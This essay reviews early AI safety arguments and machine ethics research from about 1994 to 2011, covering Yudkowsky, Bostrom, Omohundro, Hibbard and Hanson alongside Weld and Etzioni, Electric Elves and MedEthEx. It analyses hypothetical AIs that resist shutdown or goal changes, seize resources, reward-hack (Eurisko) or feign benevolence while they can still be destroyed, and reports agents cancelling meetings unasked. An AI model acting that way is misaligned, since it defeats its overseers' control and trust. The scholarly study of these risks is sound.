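Yudkowsky begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A does what Fred said but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

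He then extended the idea to all of humanity. The AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were the people they hoped to be, and had matured together. Each condition removes a different kind of mistake. More knowledge corrects Fred's guess about the boxes. If Fred wants to kill a man out of hatred, but also wants to become a person who doesn't hate, the AI should give weight to the second wish. People also change their minds by talking to one another, so the AI should not work out each person's wishes in isolation.

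The AI would act only where these improved wishes agreed. Yudkowsky wanted agreement to depend on how strong and settled a wish was as well as how many people held it, so a strong and settled wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. He also wanted the AI to need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves turned out to value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot follow, that might justify protecting the cheesecakes that exist, but not filling everybody's life with cheesecake. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to work out, the AI should stop or call a programmer.

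Yudkowsky intended the procedure as a starting point that humanity, through its improved wishes, could rewrite or abolish. When people asked why the AI shouldn't just give each person what he or she would want, he answered that humanity could later switch from a collective procedure to an individual one. Under an individual procedure, he argued, no one could ever revise the rules for how people's wishes affect each other, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent.

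He was less sure whether anyone should check the result before the AI acted on it. He considered a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted future and answer only yes or no. But even a decent judge might be horrified by a good future and reject it. For example, an American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might have vetoed it because of interracial marriage.

The essay gives no method for doing any of this. Yudkowsky writes that an AI would do "something complicated" to get from a readout of Fred's brain to what Fred would want. He calls his measures of confusion and uncertainty ad hoc. Burden et al. read the proposal as a design philosophy rather than a blueprint, and point out that it does not specify how much agreement is enough.

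Yudkowsky thought the hard part of the problem was building an AI whose goal, whatever its makers intended, didn't amount in practice to wiping out humanity. He too considered deciding what an AI should want less difficult, and called it a distraction because it was the easiest part to argue about. He thought that keeping a goal fixed while the AI rewrote itself was "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint", but offered no theory to support this.

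Yudkowsky realised that he had confused a procedure for choosing the future with a description of a pleasant future. He left the confusion in the essay, but called the text "already obsolete" after two days and said he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. In their 2010 summary, Yudkowsky and colleagues still suggested that an AI might do what we would have told it to do if we knew everything it knows. They pointed out that an AI built in 1800 with the explicit values of that time might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

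### Hibbard and the smiley faces

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, suggested a simpler approach. Engineers would first train machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build the result into more capable machines as their basic values, so that those machines were rewarded for human happiness and punished for unhappiness.

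In 2003 Hibbard criticised the institute's guidelines on Friendly AI, mainly on political grounds. The guidelines were based on *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky had argued against regulation and expected the most advanced projects to have the researchers best able to handle Friendliness. Hibbard thought history showed that trusting the good intentions of individuals was dangerous, and he wanted elected governments to set rules for AI. He also objected that the guidelines depended on words such as "valid" and "mistaken" without defining them strictly enough for anyone to check a design against them.

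Yudkowsky and colleagues gave the institute's case against restriction in their 2010 summary. They argued that the potential benefits of AI, and the advantage it would give whoever had it, were so large that a restrictive worldwide treaty would be hard to enforce. This is a reasonable objection to a global ban, but it doesn't address Hibbard's point that somebody outside a project should be able to inspect it, or his complaint about definitions.

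Yudkowsky's argument against Hibbard's own plan was stronger. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* he had warned that an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He developed the point in a chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, this time naming Hibbard. He told a story about army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It did well on their photographs but failed on new ones. The researchers' photographs of tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not find a first-hand report of this.

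Hibbard saw a draft and replied that the comparison did not hold for reinforcement learning in general. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, engineers could also build a system that recognised human expressions better than any person, and it would not mistake a molecular smiley face for a happy human. He added that in 2004 he had replaced his 2001 proposal with a two-layer system, in which people's expressions of agreement would train the machine to recognise happiness, and the happiness it recognised would then train its actions.

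Yudkowsky answered in a blog post that a superintelligence would certainly be able to tell a person from a tiny picture, but that what mattered was whether its training had given it a goal that depended on the difference. If every smile in the training examples belonged to a real person, "happy people" and "things shaped like smiles" would fit the examples equally well, so the examples could not determine which of them the machine would pursue.

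Hibbard's second layer let people add examples, which would help if they noticed the mistake in time. Neither man ran an experiment to test the disagreement. In 2008, researchers could easily have run a small one by training an image classifier on misleading pictures, although it would have shown nothing about a superintelligence.

### Bostrom's list of dangers and the paperclips

Bostrom's papers were shorter than Yudkowsky's and easier for an academic to classify. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that humanity cannot manage existential risks by trial and error because it would not survive a mistake.

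He ranked the ways humanity might come to a sudden end by how probable he thought them, though he offered the order only as a basis for discussion. A badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off. He also thought it would be misguided to put the total risk of an existential disaster below 25%. He presented this as a subjective opinion, and the paper contains no calculation to support it.

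The paperclip example comes from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003). A well-meaning team makes a mistake in designing a superintelligence, and its only goal turns out to be making as many paperclips as possible. This goal has no stopping point, so the superintelligence keeps looking for better methods, and it improves itself because a smarter machine would find more of them. It foresees that people may try to change its goal, and it resists them because a machine with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. Eventually it turns the Earth into paperclip factories and then expands into space.

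The machine in this story may know perfectly well that its makers never wanted this outcome. It can use that knowledge to predict what they will do, but the knowledge gives it no reason to stop. Innovation Toronto's *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control*, a later press account, calls the scenario apparently silly. Bostrom chose paperclips because nobody could mistake making them for a noble purpose.

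The example depends on three large assumptions: that a very intelligent machine can have a stupid goal, that it would pursue the goal without any limit, and that it could defeat everyone who tried to stop it. Bostrom supported the first by saying that artificial minds need not share human motives, and the third with his definition of a superintelligence, which covers social skills as well as science. He did not describe how such a machine would get control of its first factory.

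Bostrom thought a good goal would be as stable as a bad one, so a superintelligence that began with a friendly goal would not deliberately get rid of it. He recommended philanthropy as the goal. He concluded that developers should build superintelligence with great care but as soon as possible, because it could help humanity survive other dangers such as nanotechnology.

Bostrom later turned the assumptions into two named theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis holds, with some caveats, that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals can be. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate goals. The paper, published in the philosophy journal *Minds and Machines*, was the most careful version of the argument, and it came out after the period of neglect.

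### Omohundro's drives

Stephen Omohundro had already argued for something like the convergence thesis. He asked his readers to imagine a robot that plays chess, about as harmless a purpose as a designer could choose. Omohundro (2008) claimed in *The Basic AI Drives* that such a robot would be dangerous unless its designers took special care. His reasoning comes down to four steps:

1. The AI has goals, which a utility function can represent, and it chooses the action with the highest expected utility.
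2. It can predict how its actions will affect the world and its own future.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, keeps the same goal, works efficiently and has plenty of energy, materials and computers.
4. Unless its designers build in something that outweighs these advantages, the AI will therefore try to secure them.

Suppose the chess robot scores one point for each game it wins, and expects to win 1,000 more if it keeps running. If it lets its owner switch it off, it wins none. With only a one in ten chance of success, trying to stop the owner is still worth 100 points on average, so the robot resists even though nobody gave it a goal of survival.

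Omohundro predicted that the game-playing machine would also break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would protect its utility function from change. It would also guard against altering its own score, because a machine that did so would stop winning games. He pointed to a real case of this problem in Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote to discover useful rules. One of its rules had earned a high value by crediting itself with discoveries that other rules had made.

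The argument doesn't require a particular kind of AI or a particular goal, which makes it more general than Bostrom's example. Omohundro based it on his own earlier paper, which applied John von Neumann's mathematical economics to advanced AI. In that theory, an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, but the theory doesn't specify what the agent values. A robot that valued obeying its owner might switch itself off when told to, and Omohundro's condition about special precautions allows for this.

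The weakest step is the assumption that advanced AI will maximise anything so consistently. Burden et al. observe that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously do so, and that it is unclear whether a superintelligence would. Omohundro argued that a system able to improve itself would remove its own inconsistencies because they waste resources. That is plausible for a system that already has fairly clear goals, but less convincing for one whose behaviour comes from a jumble of habits, as human behaviour seems to.

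### How fast would it happen?

If AI developed slowly, people would have time to notice the robot's behaviour and fix it. Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", explains why he thought they might not have that time.

Much of the chapter warns against imagining an AI as a strange kind of person. People predict one another by asking what they would do themselves. This works because human brains are alike, but an AI could be very different from all of them. "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," he wrote, but it could use the atoms in your body for something else.

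Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, as an analogy for how fast an AI might improve itself. In a chain reaction, each neutron causes the release of others. The reaction grows if 1,000 neutrons lead on average to more than 1,000 in the next generation, and dies away if they lead to fewer. In Fermi's reactor, each generation had up to 1.0006 times as many neutrons as the last, and the reaction kept doubling until he shut it down. Yudkowsky thought self-improvement might have a similar threshold. An AI whose improvements each led to slightly less than one further improvement would soon stall, while one just above the threshold could improve faster and faster. People could then learn little from years of slow AI research about how fast an AI would improve once it had crossed the threshold.

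The example of a nuclear chain reaction shows that a sudden change is possible. It doesn't show that self-improvement would behave the same way, because later improvements may become harder to find, whereas neutrons don't become harder to produce as a chain reaction grows.

Robin Hanson challenged Yudkowsky on this point in their blog debate at the end of 2008. He accepted that machine intelligence could greatly speed up growth. By his estimates, the human economy had doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, about every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years since the industrial revolution. Another jump of similar size could cut the doubling time to weeks or months. But he expected the whole economy to speed up together, with many firms building AI, trading with one another and copying what worked.

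Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's scenario as a single AI going from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world in about a week. He guessed that this would require some sixty doublings of its abilities, and said that hardly any specialist in AI or economic growth would predict this. He thought intelligence came mostly from a large stock of detailed knowledge, which takes a long time to collect and which nobody can acquire through a single insight.

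Yudkowsky replied that economic history covers only growth produced by human brains, which had stayed much the same throughout. An AI, he argued, could redesign its own mind. He thought human evolution was the better precedent, because the human brain is only a few times larger than a chimpanzee's and built on a similar plan, yet only humans went to the Moon. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky was relying on his own new concepts, which nobody had tested against other cases.

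Hanson and Yudkowsky did not reach agreement. Hanson had the better evidence, in that other economists could check his growth figures, but he was extrapolating from three periods. Yudkowsky had a good reason to doubt that those periods applied, but much less evidence for the alternative. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues made the case more cautiously. They acknowledged that the easiest improvements might run out, but argued that plenty of cheap hardware might already be available when someone wrote the software, so the first capable AI could immediately run in many fast copies.

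### Can anyone prove that an AI is friendly?

If an AI could take over within a week, its makers would have to get its goals right before they started it. Yudkowsky therefore hoped for designs that engineers could prove to be Friendly. In 2006 Shane Legg argued in a blog post that nobody could prove this about a sufficiently powerful AI.

Such proofs can be hard. For example, a program might search for an exception to an unsolved mathematical conjecture and do harm only if it finds one. Proving the program harmless would require proving the conjecture. Also, no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever do a given thing. Goertzel, in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, cites Legg for a different difficulty, which is that mathematicians would first need a formal definition of Friendliness, and this is harder to write than it looks. Goertzel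 also expected the proof to require dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics.

Yudkowsky and colleagues replied to this kind of objection by giving up on guarantees about what an AI would bring about in the world and hoping only for guarantees about what it was trying to do. Nobody could have proved from Deep Blue's code that it would beat Kasparov, but an engineer could check that it searched for winning positions and not losing ones. Engineers can also choose a program that is easy to analyse, so they do not necessarily need a method that works for all programs.

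They also argued that an AI with a good goal would keep it. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he doesn't want people to die. An AI that wanted to be Friendly would likewise reject changes to its code that would make it unfriendly, provided it could foresee their effects. That condition is hard to meet for an AI that, in their own example, might make a million changes in a row.

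The reply answers only part of the objection, because nobody had a definition of what is good for humanity as exact as the definition of a winning position in chess. The summary calls human values extremely complicated and suggests that an AI might have to learn them by observing people and asking questions. A proof would then have to cover the learning as well.

Goertzel attacked the wider argument in an October 2010 blog essay, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The "scary idea" was that anyone who built an advanced AGI without a proof of its safety would very probably cause human extinction. He wrote that he knew of no rigorous statement of the argument, so he had pieced together the reasons for it from conversations and online material. By his account, the institute's supporters believed that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would be indifferent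 to people, that even a small error in copying human values would be disastrous, and that an AGI would at some point improve itself too quickly to stop.

Goertzel thought a rapid takeoff was possible. But he pointed out that engineers would design an AGI rather than pick a mind at random, and that people would teach it and live alongside it, as parents do with a child. He saw no good evidence that roughly human values would break down in a machine, and observed that human values differ considerably between people and have changed over time. He wanted researchers to build limited AGI systems first, study how they behaved, and develop a theory of their ethics from the results.

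Yudkowsky had responded to part of this in a 2009 essay, *Value is Fragile*. An AI with every human value except boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever, and most people would regard that future as worthless. The example shows that one omission could be disastrous in a machine that pursues its values to the limit, but not how likely an engineer is to leave something out. Yudkowsky and colleagues also objected to the plan of learning from early systems. An unsafe AI might imitate benevolence for as long as people could destroy it, so good behaviour in the laboratory would prove little. This is a serious objection to tests on an AI clever enough to deceive its makers, but it hardly applies to the simple systems Goertzel wanted to start with.

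### What had passed review?

The table lists the main texts in order of publication.

| Text | Where it appeared | Outside review | Experiments or proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) | Singularity Institute | None beyond readers' comments | None |
| *Existential Risks* (2002) | *Journal of Evolution and Technology* | Journal peer review | None |
| *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) | Volume from a systems research institute | Editors of the volume | None |
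| *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) | Singularity Institute | None | None |
| *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) | Proceedings of the first AGI conference | Conference editors, including Goertzel | No new ones; uses existing economic theory |
| Yudkowsky's chapter (2008) | *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Oxford University Press | Editors, including Bostrom | None |

Oxford's repository lists Bostrom's *Existential Risks* as peer reviewed. The journal that published it had started in 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism*, under the World Transhumanist Association that Bostrom co-founded, so even this paper was sent to referees by a journal from his own movement. Hibbard, Legg, Hanson and Goertzel, who all had doctorates or were about to get one, published their criticisms of the institute mainly on websites and blogs, where a computer scientist who followed the field through its journals would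 not have seen them.

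## What did machine ethics and safe-agent research do in the same years?

Researchers who wanted to stop machines from doing harm could publish in ordinary computer science conferences and journals, as long as they wrote about machines that people knew how to build. Several started from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. Clarke (1993) discussed what the laws implied for information technology in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, published in the magazine *IEEE Computer*. A year later, two computer scientists at the University of Washington turned part of the first law into an algorithm.

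### Constraints for a planning program

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) begins with two imaginary accidents in which machines do what their users asked. A robot repairs a pothole but leaves its steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A software agent, told to get a disk below 90% full, deletes irreplaceable files without copying them to tape.

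Weld and Etzioni worked with planners, which are programs that take a description of the world, a goal, and a list of actions and their effects, and find a series of actions that reaches the goal. An ordinary planner accepts any series that works, so it may free disk space by deleting the only copy of a file.

They added two kinds of constraint. A "dont-disturb" constraint specifies a condition that no action may make false, and it overrides the user's orders. A "restore" constraint specifies a condition that the agent may make false while it works but should restore before it finishes. For example, an agent may uncompress old mail files to search them if it compresses them again afterwards. The user's orders override "restore" constraints.

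To protect files, the user gives the agent a dont-disturb constraint with the condition that every file is either on tape or still on the disk. If W₀ is the state of the world at the start and Wⱼ is its state after the agent's jth action, then whatever satisfies the condition in W₀ must also satisfy it in every Wⱼ. Suppose the planner considers deleting a file called paper.tex, which nobody has backed up:

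| | On tape? | On disk? | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent acts | No | Yes | Holds |
| It deletes the file at once | No | No | Broken |
| It copies the file to tape, then deletes it | Yes | No | Holds |

The planner checks for such conflicts each time it considers a new action. It can go ahead if the harmful effect was already true at the start, but paper.tex exists. If an effect happens only under certain conditions, the planner can make sure those conditions are absent, but deletion is unconditional. It must therefore either back up the file first or drop the deletion and look for another way to free space. If there is no safe way, the agent refuses the order.

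The constraint forbids only new damage. If a private file is already readable by everyone, the agent doesn't have to fix it. The agent can therefore satisfy any set of dont-disturb constraints by doing nothing, so they can never contradict each other. Checking the constraints is also quick. Weld and Etzioni had considered using a utility function instead, but the agent might then have to compare every possible plan to find the best one.

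They acknowledged that their agent knew everything relevant about the world, that nothing changed unless it acted, and that it couldn't weigh a small harm against a large benefit. They also doubted that anyone could easily add the second half of Asimov's law, since an agent with a duty to prevent harm might spend all its time looking for dangers and neglect useful work.

Someone also has to anticipate each kind of damage, so an agent with only a rule about files could still leave a steamroller on the highway. But the agent had no reason to resist when its users changed its constraints, as Yudkowsky feared an AI might, because its plans were about files and not about itself.

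### Agents that learn

Weld and Etzioni called their paper a "call to arms", but few people responded. Diana Gordon of the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington was one who did. She was interested in agents that keep learning after their designers have checked them. For example, a rover on another planet may have to change its plan when something unexpected happens, and the new plan may break a rule that the old one followed.

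In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Gordon (2000) wrote each plan as a finite list of states with rules for moving between them. A method called model checking goes through every state the plan can reach and either confirms that a required property holds or produces a counterexample. In her main example, one rover collects samples and passes them to a second, which takes them to a lander. The rovers' plans have two states each and the lander's has three, which makes 12 combinations. Each additional two-state rover would double that number, so rechecking everything after each change soon takes too long.

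Gordon proved that some kinds of learning can never break certain classes of rules, so the agent doesn't need to recheck those rules after learning. For other kinds, she wrote algorithms that recheck only what the change affects. In her tests, one of these was up to half a billion times faster than the standard method. Her proofs about self-changing agents covered only simple plans and precisely written rules, but she had them a year before Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, which contained no such proofs.

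David Pynadath and Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California had a more practical reason to take an interest. Their research group used Electric Elves, a system that gave each member a software agent named Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user to give talks. Friday learned from its user's choices when to act without asking. If it asked and got no answer within five minutes, it went ahead on its own.

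*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) reports several failures. Tambe's Friday agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had drawn too general a lesson from its examples. Pynadath's cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when he didn't respond within five minutes. Another agent delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because it was correctly applying a rule that didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else.

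The group replaced the learned rules with a calculation. Friday valued a decision by the user as its expected quality minus a penalty for keeping others waiting, allowing for uncertainty about when the user would reply. It could then compare sequences of steps, such as asking the user, postponing the meeting by 15 minutes, asking again, and only then deciding for itself.

Some users still wanted firmer control. *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2001) let users forbid or require specific actions, and proved that the algorithm would follow these rules. Scerri and colleagues write that the new system made consistently sensible decisions over several months, although they were judging their own work. The mistakes did only trivial harm, but the group had records of a learning system making them in daily use, which nobody writing about superintelligence had.

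Little work followed. Tambe returned to the subject in *Asimovian Multiagents*, written with Schurr, Varakantham, the computer scientist Barbara Grosz and others. In 2009, a volume on safety in multi-agent systems reprinted Weld and Etzioni's paper, by then 15 years old.

### Machine ethics becomes a field

Weld and Etzioni left users to decide what counted as harm, whereas machine ethics was about how a machine could work out for itself what was right. Mitchell Waldrop, the journalist who spoke about the public's fears at the 1984 panel, used the name in 1987, but the field took shape only after 2000.

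That year Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser published *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent*, which distinguished two approaches. In the top-down approach, engineers turn an ethical theory into a procedure. The theory might be utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, or a set of rules like Asimov's. In the bottom-up approach, the machine acquires good behaviour through learning, simulated evolution or repeated adjustment by engineers.

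Both approaches have obvious difficulties. A utilitarian machine would have to predict the effects of its actions on everyone, with no clear stopping point. A machine that learned its behaviour might learn something other than what its teachers intended. Wallach (2007) added in a talk that it is hard to evolve any complex agent inside a computer, let alone a moral one.

Allen and his co-authors also considered how to tell whether a machine had succeeded. In Turing's test for intelligence, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by its answers. A moral machine might fail such a test by behaving better than people do, so they suggested a comparative version in which the judge says which of two agents acted less morally.

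No program in 2000 could have competed seriously in this test. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* describes a much later experiment in which 299 American adults compared moral judgements by people and by the language model GPT-4. When they did not know the source, they rated GPT-4's judgements higher on almost every measure. This shows that a program can write persuasively about morality, but not that it would act well.

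In autumn 2005, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a symposium on machine ethics. AAAI lists its chairs as computer scientist Michael Anderson, philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, and Chris Armen. The proceedings, AAAI (2005), contain 19 papers, including one on a robot guided by utilitarianism, several on logic or Kantian duties, and one on the legal status of machines.

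The next summer, *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, a magazine for AI researchers, devoted much of an issue to machine ethics. The bibliography site researchr lists eight articles on the subject in that issue, most by contributors to the symposium. Machine ethics therefore had respectable places to publish, but not many more people than the groups that worried about superintelligence.

### How a program learned a rule of medical ethics

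Anderson, Anderson and Armen began with a utilitarian program called Jeremy, after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, which they describe in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006). For each person an action affects, the user estimates the pleasure or displeasure on a scale from 2 to −2, and its likelihood as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the results. If a party would very likely delight one person (0.8 × 2) and might slightly annoy another (0.5 × −1), the party scores 1.1.

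They gave up this theory because, like most ethicists, they thought it could justify killing one person to save five. They preferred the philosopher W. D. Ross's view that people have several duties and that a stronger duty can override a weaker one. Ross gave no method for deciding which duty is stronger in a particular case, so the team tried to have a program learn one from cases on which ethicists agreed.

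Their program, MedEthEx, dealt with a single dilemma, whether a health worker should accept a competent adult patient's refusal of a treatment the worker had recommended or try again to change the patient's mind. The program used three duties: to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. An ethicist scored each possible action on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction.

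The dilemma has 18 possible cases, because the harm at stake can be none, some or severe, the benefit can be none, some or large, and the patient's decision either is or isn't fully autonomous. The team trained MedEthEx on four of these cases. The last three columns of the table give the right action's score minus the other action's score.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Right action | Harm | Good | Autonomy |
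|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would probably save his life, because of long-held religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| A drug that might ease some symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would let him live a few months longer, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Simple surgery to remove a large growth on his face, probably because of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

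The program then looked for a rule that was true of these four choices and false when it swapped the right and wrong actions. The rule it found has four conditions, and an action is preferable if it meets any one of them. For example, an action is preferable if it beats the alternative by at least 3 on autonomy, whatever the other scores are, or if it beats the alternative by at least 1 on avoiding harm and is no more than 2 behind on autonomy.

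Under MedEthEx's rule, the health worker should try again only if the patient's decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would cause some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. Suppose a patient refuses a drug because of a false rumour. The drug would prevent severe harm but wouldn't otherwise improve his life. Trying again scores 4 higher than accepting his refusal on avoiding harm, the same on doing good and 2 lower on respecting autonomy, so MedEthEx recommends it.

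The rule gives an answer in all 18 cases and is easy to understand and check. Anderson and colleagues called it philosophically interesting. But the team could have written all 18 answers in a table, and before the program can start, the user has to decide whether the patient's decision is really autonomous, which is the hardest question. The team's own ethicist helped decide which answers were right, so the program's matching those answers is weak evidence that others would accept its judgments.

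Anderson, Anderson and Armen also presented *MedEthEx* (2006) at AAAI's main conference. The organisers were evidently willing to accept a paper on ethics if it came with a working program.

### What counts as an ethical machine?

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, tried to bring some order to the field's vocabulary in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006). He distinguished four kinds of machine:

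- An ethical-impact agent has morally important effects whether or not its designers thought about ethics. His example was the robot jockeys that replaced boys in camel races in Qatar.
- An implicit ethical agent, such as an aircraft's autopilot, has safe behaviour designed into it.
- An explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles and uses them to work out what to do.
- A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentions and free will, as an ordinary adult does.

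MedEthEx was a very limited explicit ethical agent that could only give advice. The Andersons thought machines that acted on their own should also be explicit ethical agents, so that the machines could justify their actions and apply their principles in situations nobody had foreseen.

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen argued in their book *Moral Machines* (2009) for combining top-down principles with bottom-up learning. They thought engineers were a long way from doing this in a sophisticated way, and asked whether a machine with only some moral abilities would be better than one with none. The *Philosophy Now* article "The Challenge of Moral Machines" describes the field up to then as mostly philosophical reflection with a few experiments.

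With money from the US Army, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed an "ethical governor" for armed robots, a component that sits between the robot's control system and its weapon. The governor lets the robot fire only if its orders require it and no constraint taken from the laws of war or the army's rules of engagement forbids it. It must also compare the expected harm to civilians with the military importance of the target. In one of Arkin's scenarios, a drone finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor prevents an attack.

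Arkin argued that robots could eventually behave better than soldiers do, because they would feel no fear or anger and would not need to shoot first to protect themselves. His argument depends on robots being able to tell fighters from civilians, since a rule against shooting civilians does little to protect those whom a robot mistakes for fighters. No machine of the time could make that distinction reliably.

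### McDermott's objection

Drew McDermott, the Yale computer scientist who in 1984 had imagined an AI winter, thought machine ethics was missing the main difficulty. In *Why Ethics Is a High Hurdle for AI* (2008), he distinguished reasoning about ethics from making ethical decisions. Reasoning about ethics is very hard because principles are vague and conflict, but legal reasoning is hard for the same reasons. A program can reason about ethics without making an ethical decision.

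McDermott thought an ethical decision requires a conflict between what an agent wants and what it ought to do. A woman who finds a full wallet knows she should return it but would also like to keep the money, whereas a program with a rule against keeping wallets simply applies the rule. McDermott argued that a machine would have to be capable of temptation to make a real ethical decision, and that adding decision-making to a program that reasons about ethics would not be enough.

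The Andersons had already answered a similar objection by distinguishing between doing the right thing and being morally responsible for it. Responsibility may require free will and intentions, but a machine can do the right thing if it chooses the correct action and can justify it with an acceptable principle. They also doubted that engineers should copy human selfishness in machines. People may have evolved to favour themselves, and a machine without that tendency might behave better.

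This is a good answer for anyone concerned with preventing harm. A patient who gets good advice has no reason to mind that the program was never tempted to give bad advice. McDermott's argument works better against claims that such programs are moral agents, and Moor's distinction between explicit and full ethical agents already allowed for that objection.

But both sides overlooked another way conflict could arise. Omohundro argued, also in 2008, that his chess robot would come into conflict with its owner without being selfish or tempted.

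### How far did the two groups overlap?

Machine ethics researchers usually thought about machines that would be less capable than people, work among them, and be open to step-by-step improvement by engineers. They asked what such a machine should do in a hospital or on a battlefield, while Yudkowsky and Bostrom asked what would happen if a machine became too powerful for anyone to correct. Machine ethics also produced small programs and rules that others could inspect, while the work on superintelligence did not.

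The groups agreed at least that Asimov's laws were inadequate, though they rarely discussed each other's reasons. In 2004 the Singularity Institute set up a website called *3 Laws Unsafe* to coincide with the film *I, Robot*, and Susan Leigh Anderson argued at the 2005 symposium that the laws were an unsatisfactory basis for machine ethics.

In 2007 the Andersons discussed the fear that a machine might start out ethical and later turn against people. They argued that this fear came from experience with humans, who evolved to compete with one another. Their argument doesn't answer Bostrom's 2003 paperclip example, in which the machine is dangerous without being selfish or changing its goal.

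Misunderstanding persisted into 2011. In *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen (2011) wrote that he was sceptical about the Singularity, and that the optimists among its believers expected intelligent machines to be essentially friendly. That description would have fit Yudkowsky's views in 1998, but he had changed his mind by the time Allen wrote.

Bill Hibbard tried to bring the subjects together at the 2005 symposium. He submitted *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005), which called for a broad political movement to regulate the motives of intelligent machines. The organisers rejected the paper but invited him to present a poster and a short abstract.

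In his *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, Hibbard blamed poor reviewing and criticised the papers the organisers had accepted. He wrote that almost all the proposals for building ethical machines used logic. He thought an intelligent machine would learn its own model of the world, which might override ethical rules written in logic, so he again recommended building ethics into the machine's rewards. He also complained that the symposium did not seriously discuss the practical problems intelligent machines would cause, such as nearly universal unemployment, and said he knew of another rejected paper that dealt with them.

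Hibbard was not neutral, and his call for a political movement was an odd fit for a meeting about how to build ethical machines. He also exaggerated the dominance of logic, since the proceedings include a paper on using statistics. But his point about learning was good, and it applied to MedEthEx, which learned its rule from an ethicist's scores, not from the results of its own actions.

Later contact was friendlier. Wallach's 2007 talk appeared in a journal of the Terasem Foundation, whose audience Singularity Institute speakers had addressed two years before. *Moral Machines* included a short discussion of Friendly AI. An AAAI panel on AI's long-term future also brought up both subjects in 2008 and 2009.

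In October 2009 Carl Shulman, Henrik Jonsson and Nick Tarleton, writing for the Singularity Institute, contributed two short papers on machine ethics to a computing and philosophy conference in Tokyo. *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* granted that the field's usual assumptions suited near-future robots, which would have limited abilities and live among people. It argued that these assumptions might fail for machines at least as capable as humans, and that the stakes were high enough to justify studying such machines in advance.

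The other paper, *Which Consequentialism?*, responded to work by Wallach, Allen and Moor. Some researchers had suggested giving machines a theory that judges actions by their consequences. The paper pointed out that there are many such theories, which differ on whose welfare counts and whether to add it up or average it. Ordinary moral feelings may stop people who profess one of these theories from following it to an extreme, but a machine built to follow it might have no such restraint.

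## How much money was there, and who gave it?

Universities employed most people who worked on machine ethics, but the Singularity Institute had to raise the money for every salary itself. Until late 2002, one couple paid and housed its only researcher. By 2010 its income had grown to about $900,000 a year, and one donor gave roughly a quarter of it.

### One researcher's living costs

The couple were Brian and Sabine Atkins, who had founded the institute with Yudkowsky. His research fellowship paid $24,000 a year, and he lived rent-free in a property they owned. In April 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) announced in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* that the institute had become a public charity and that American donors could deduct their gifts from their taxable income.

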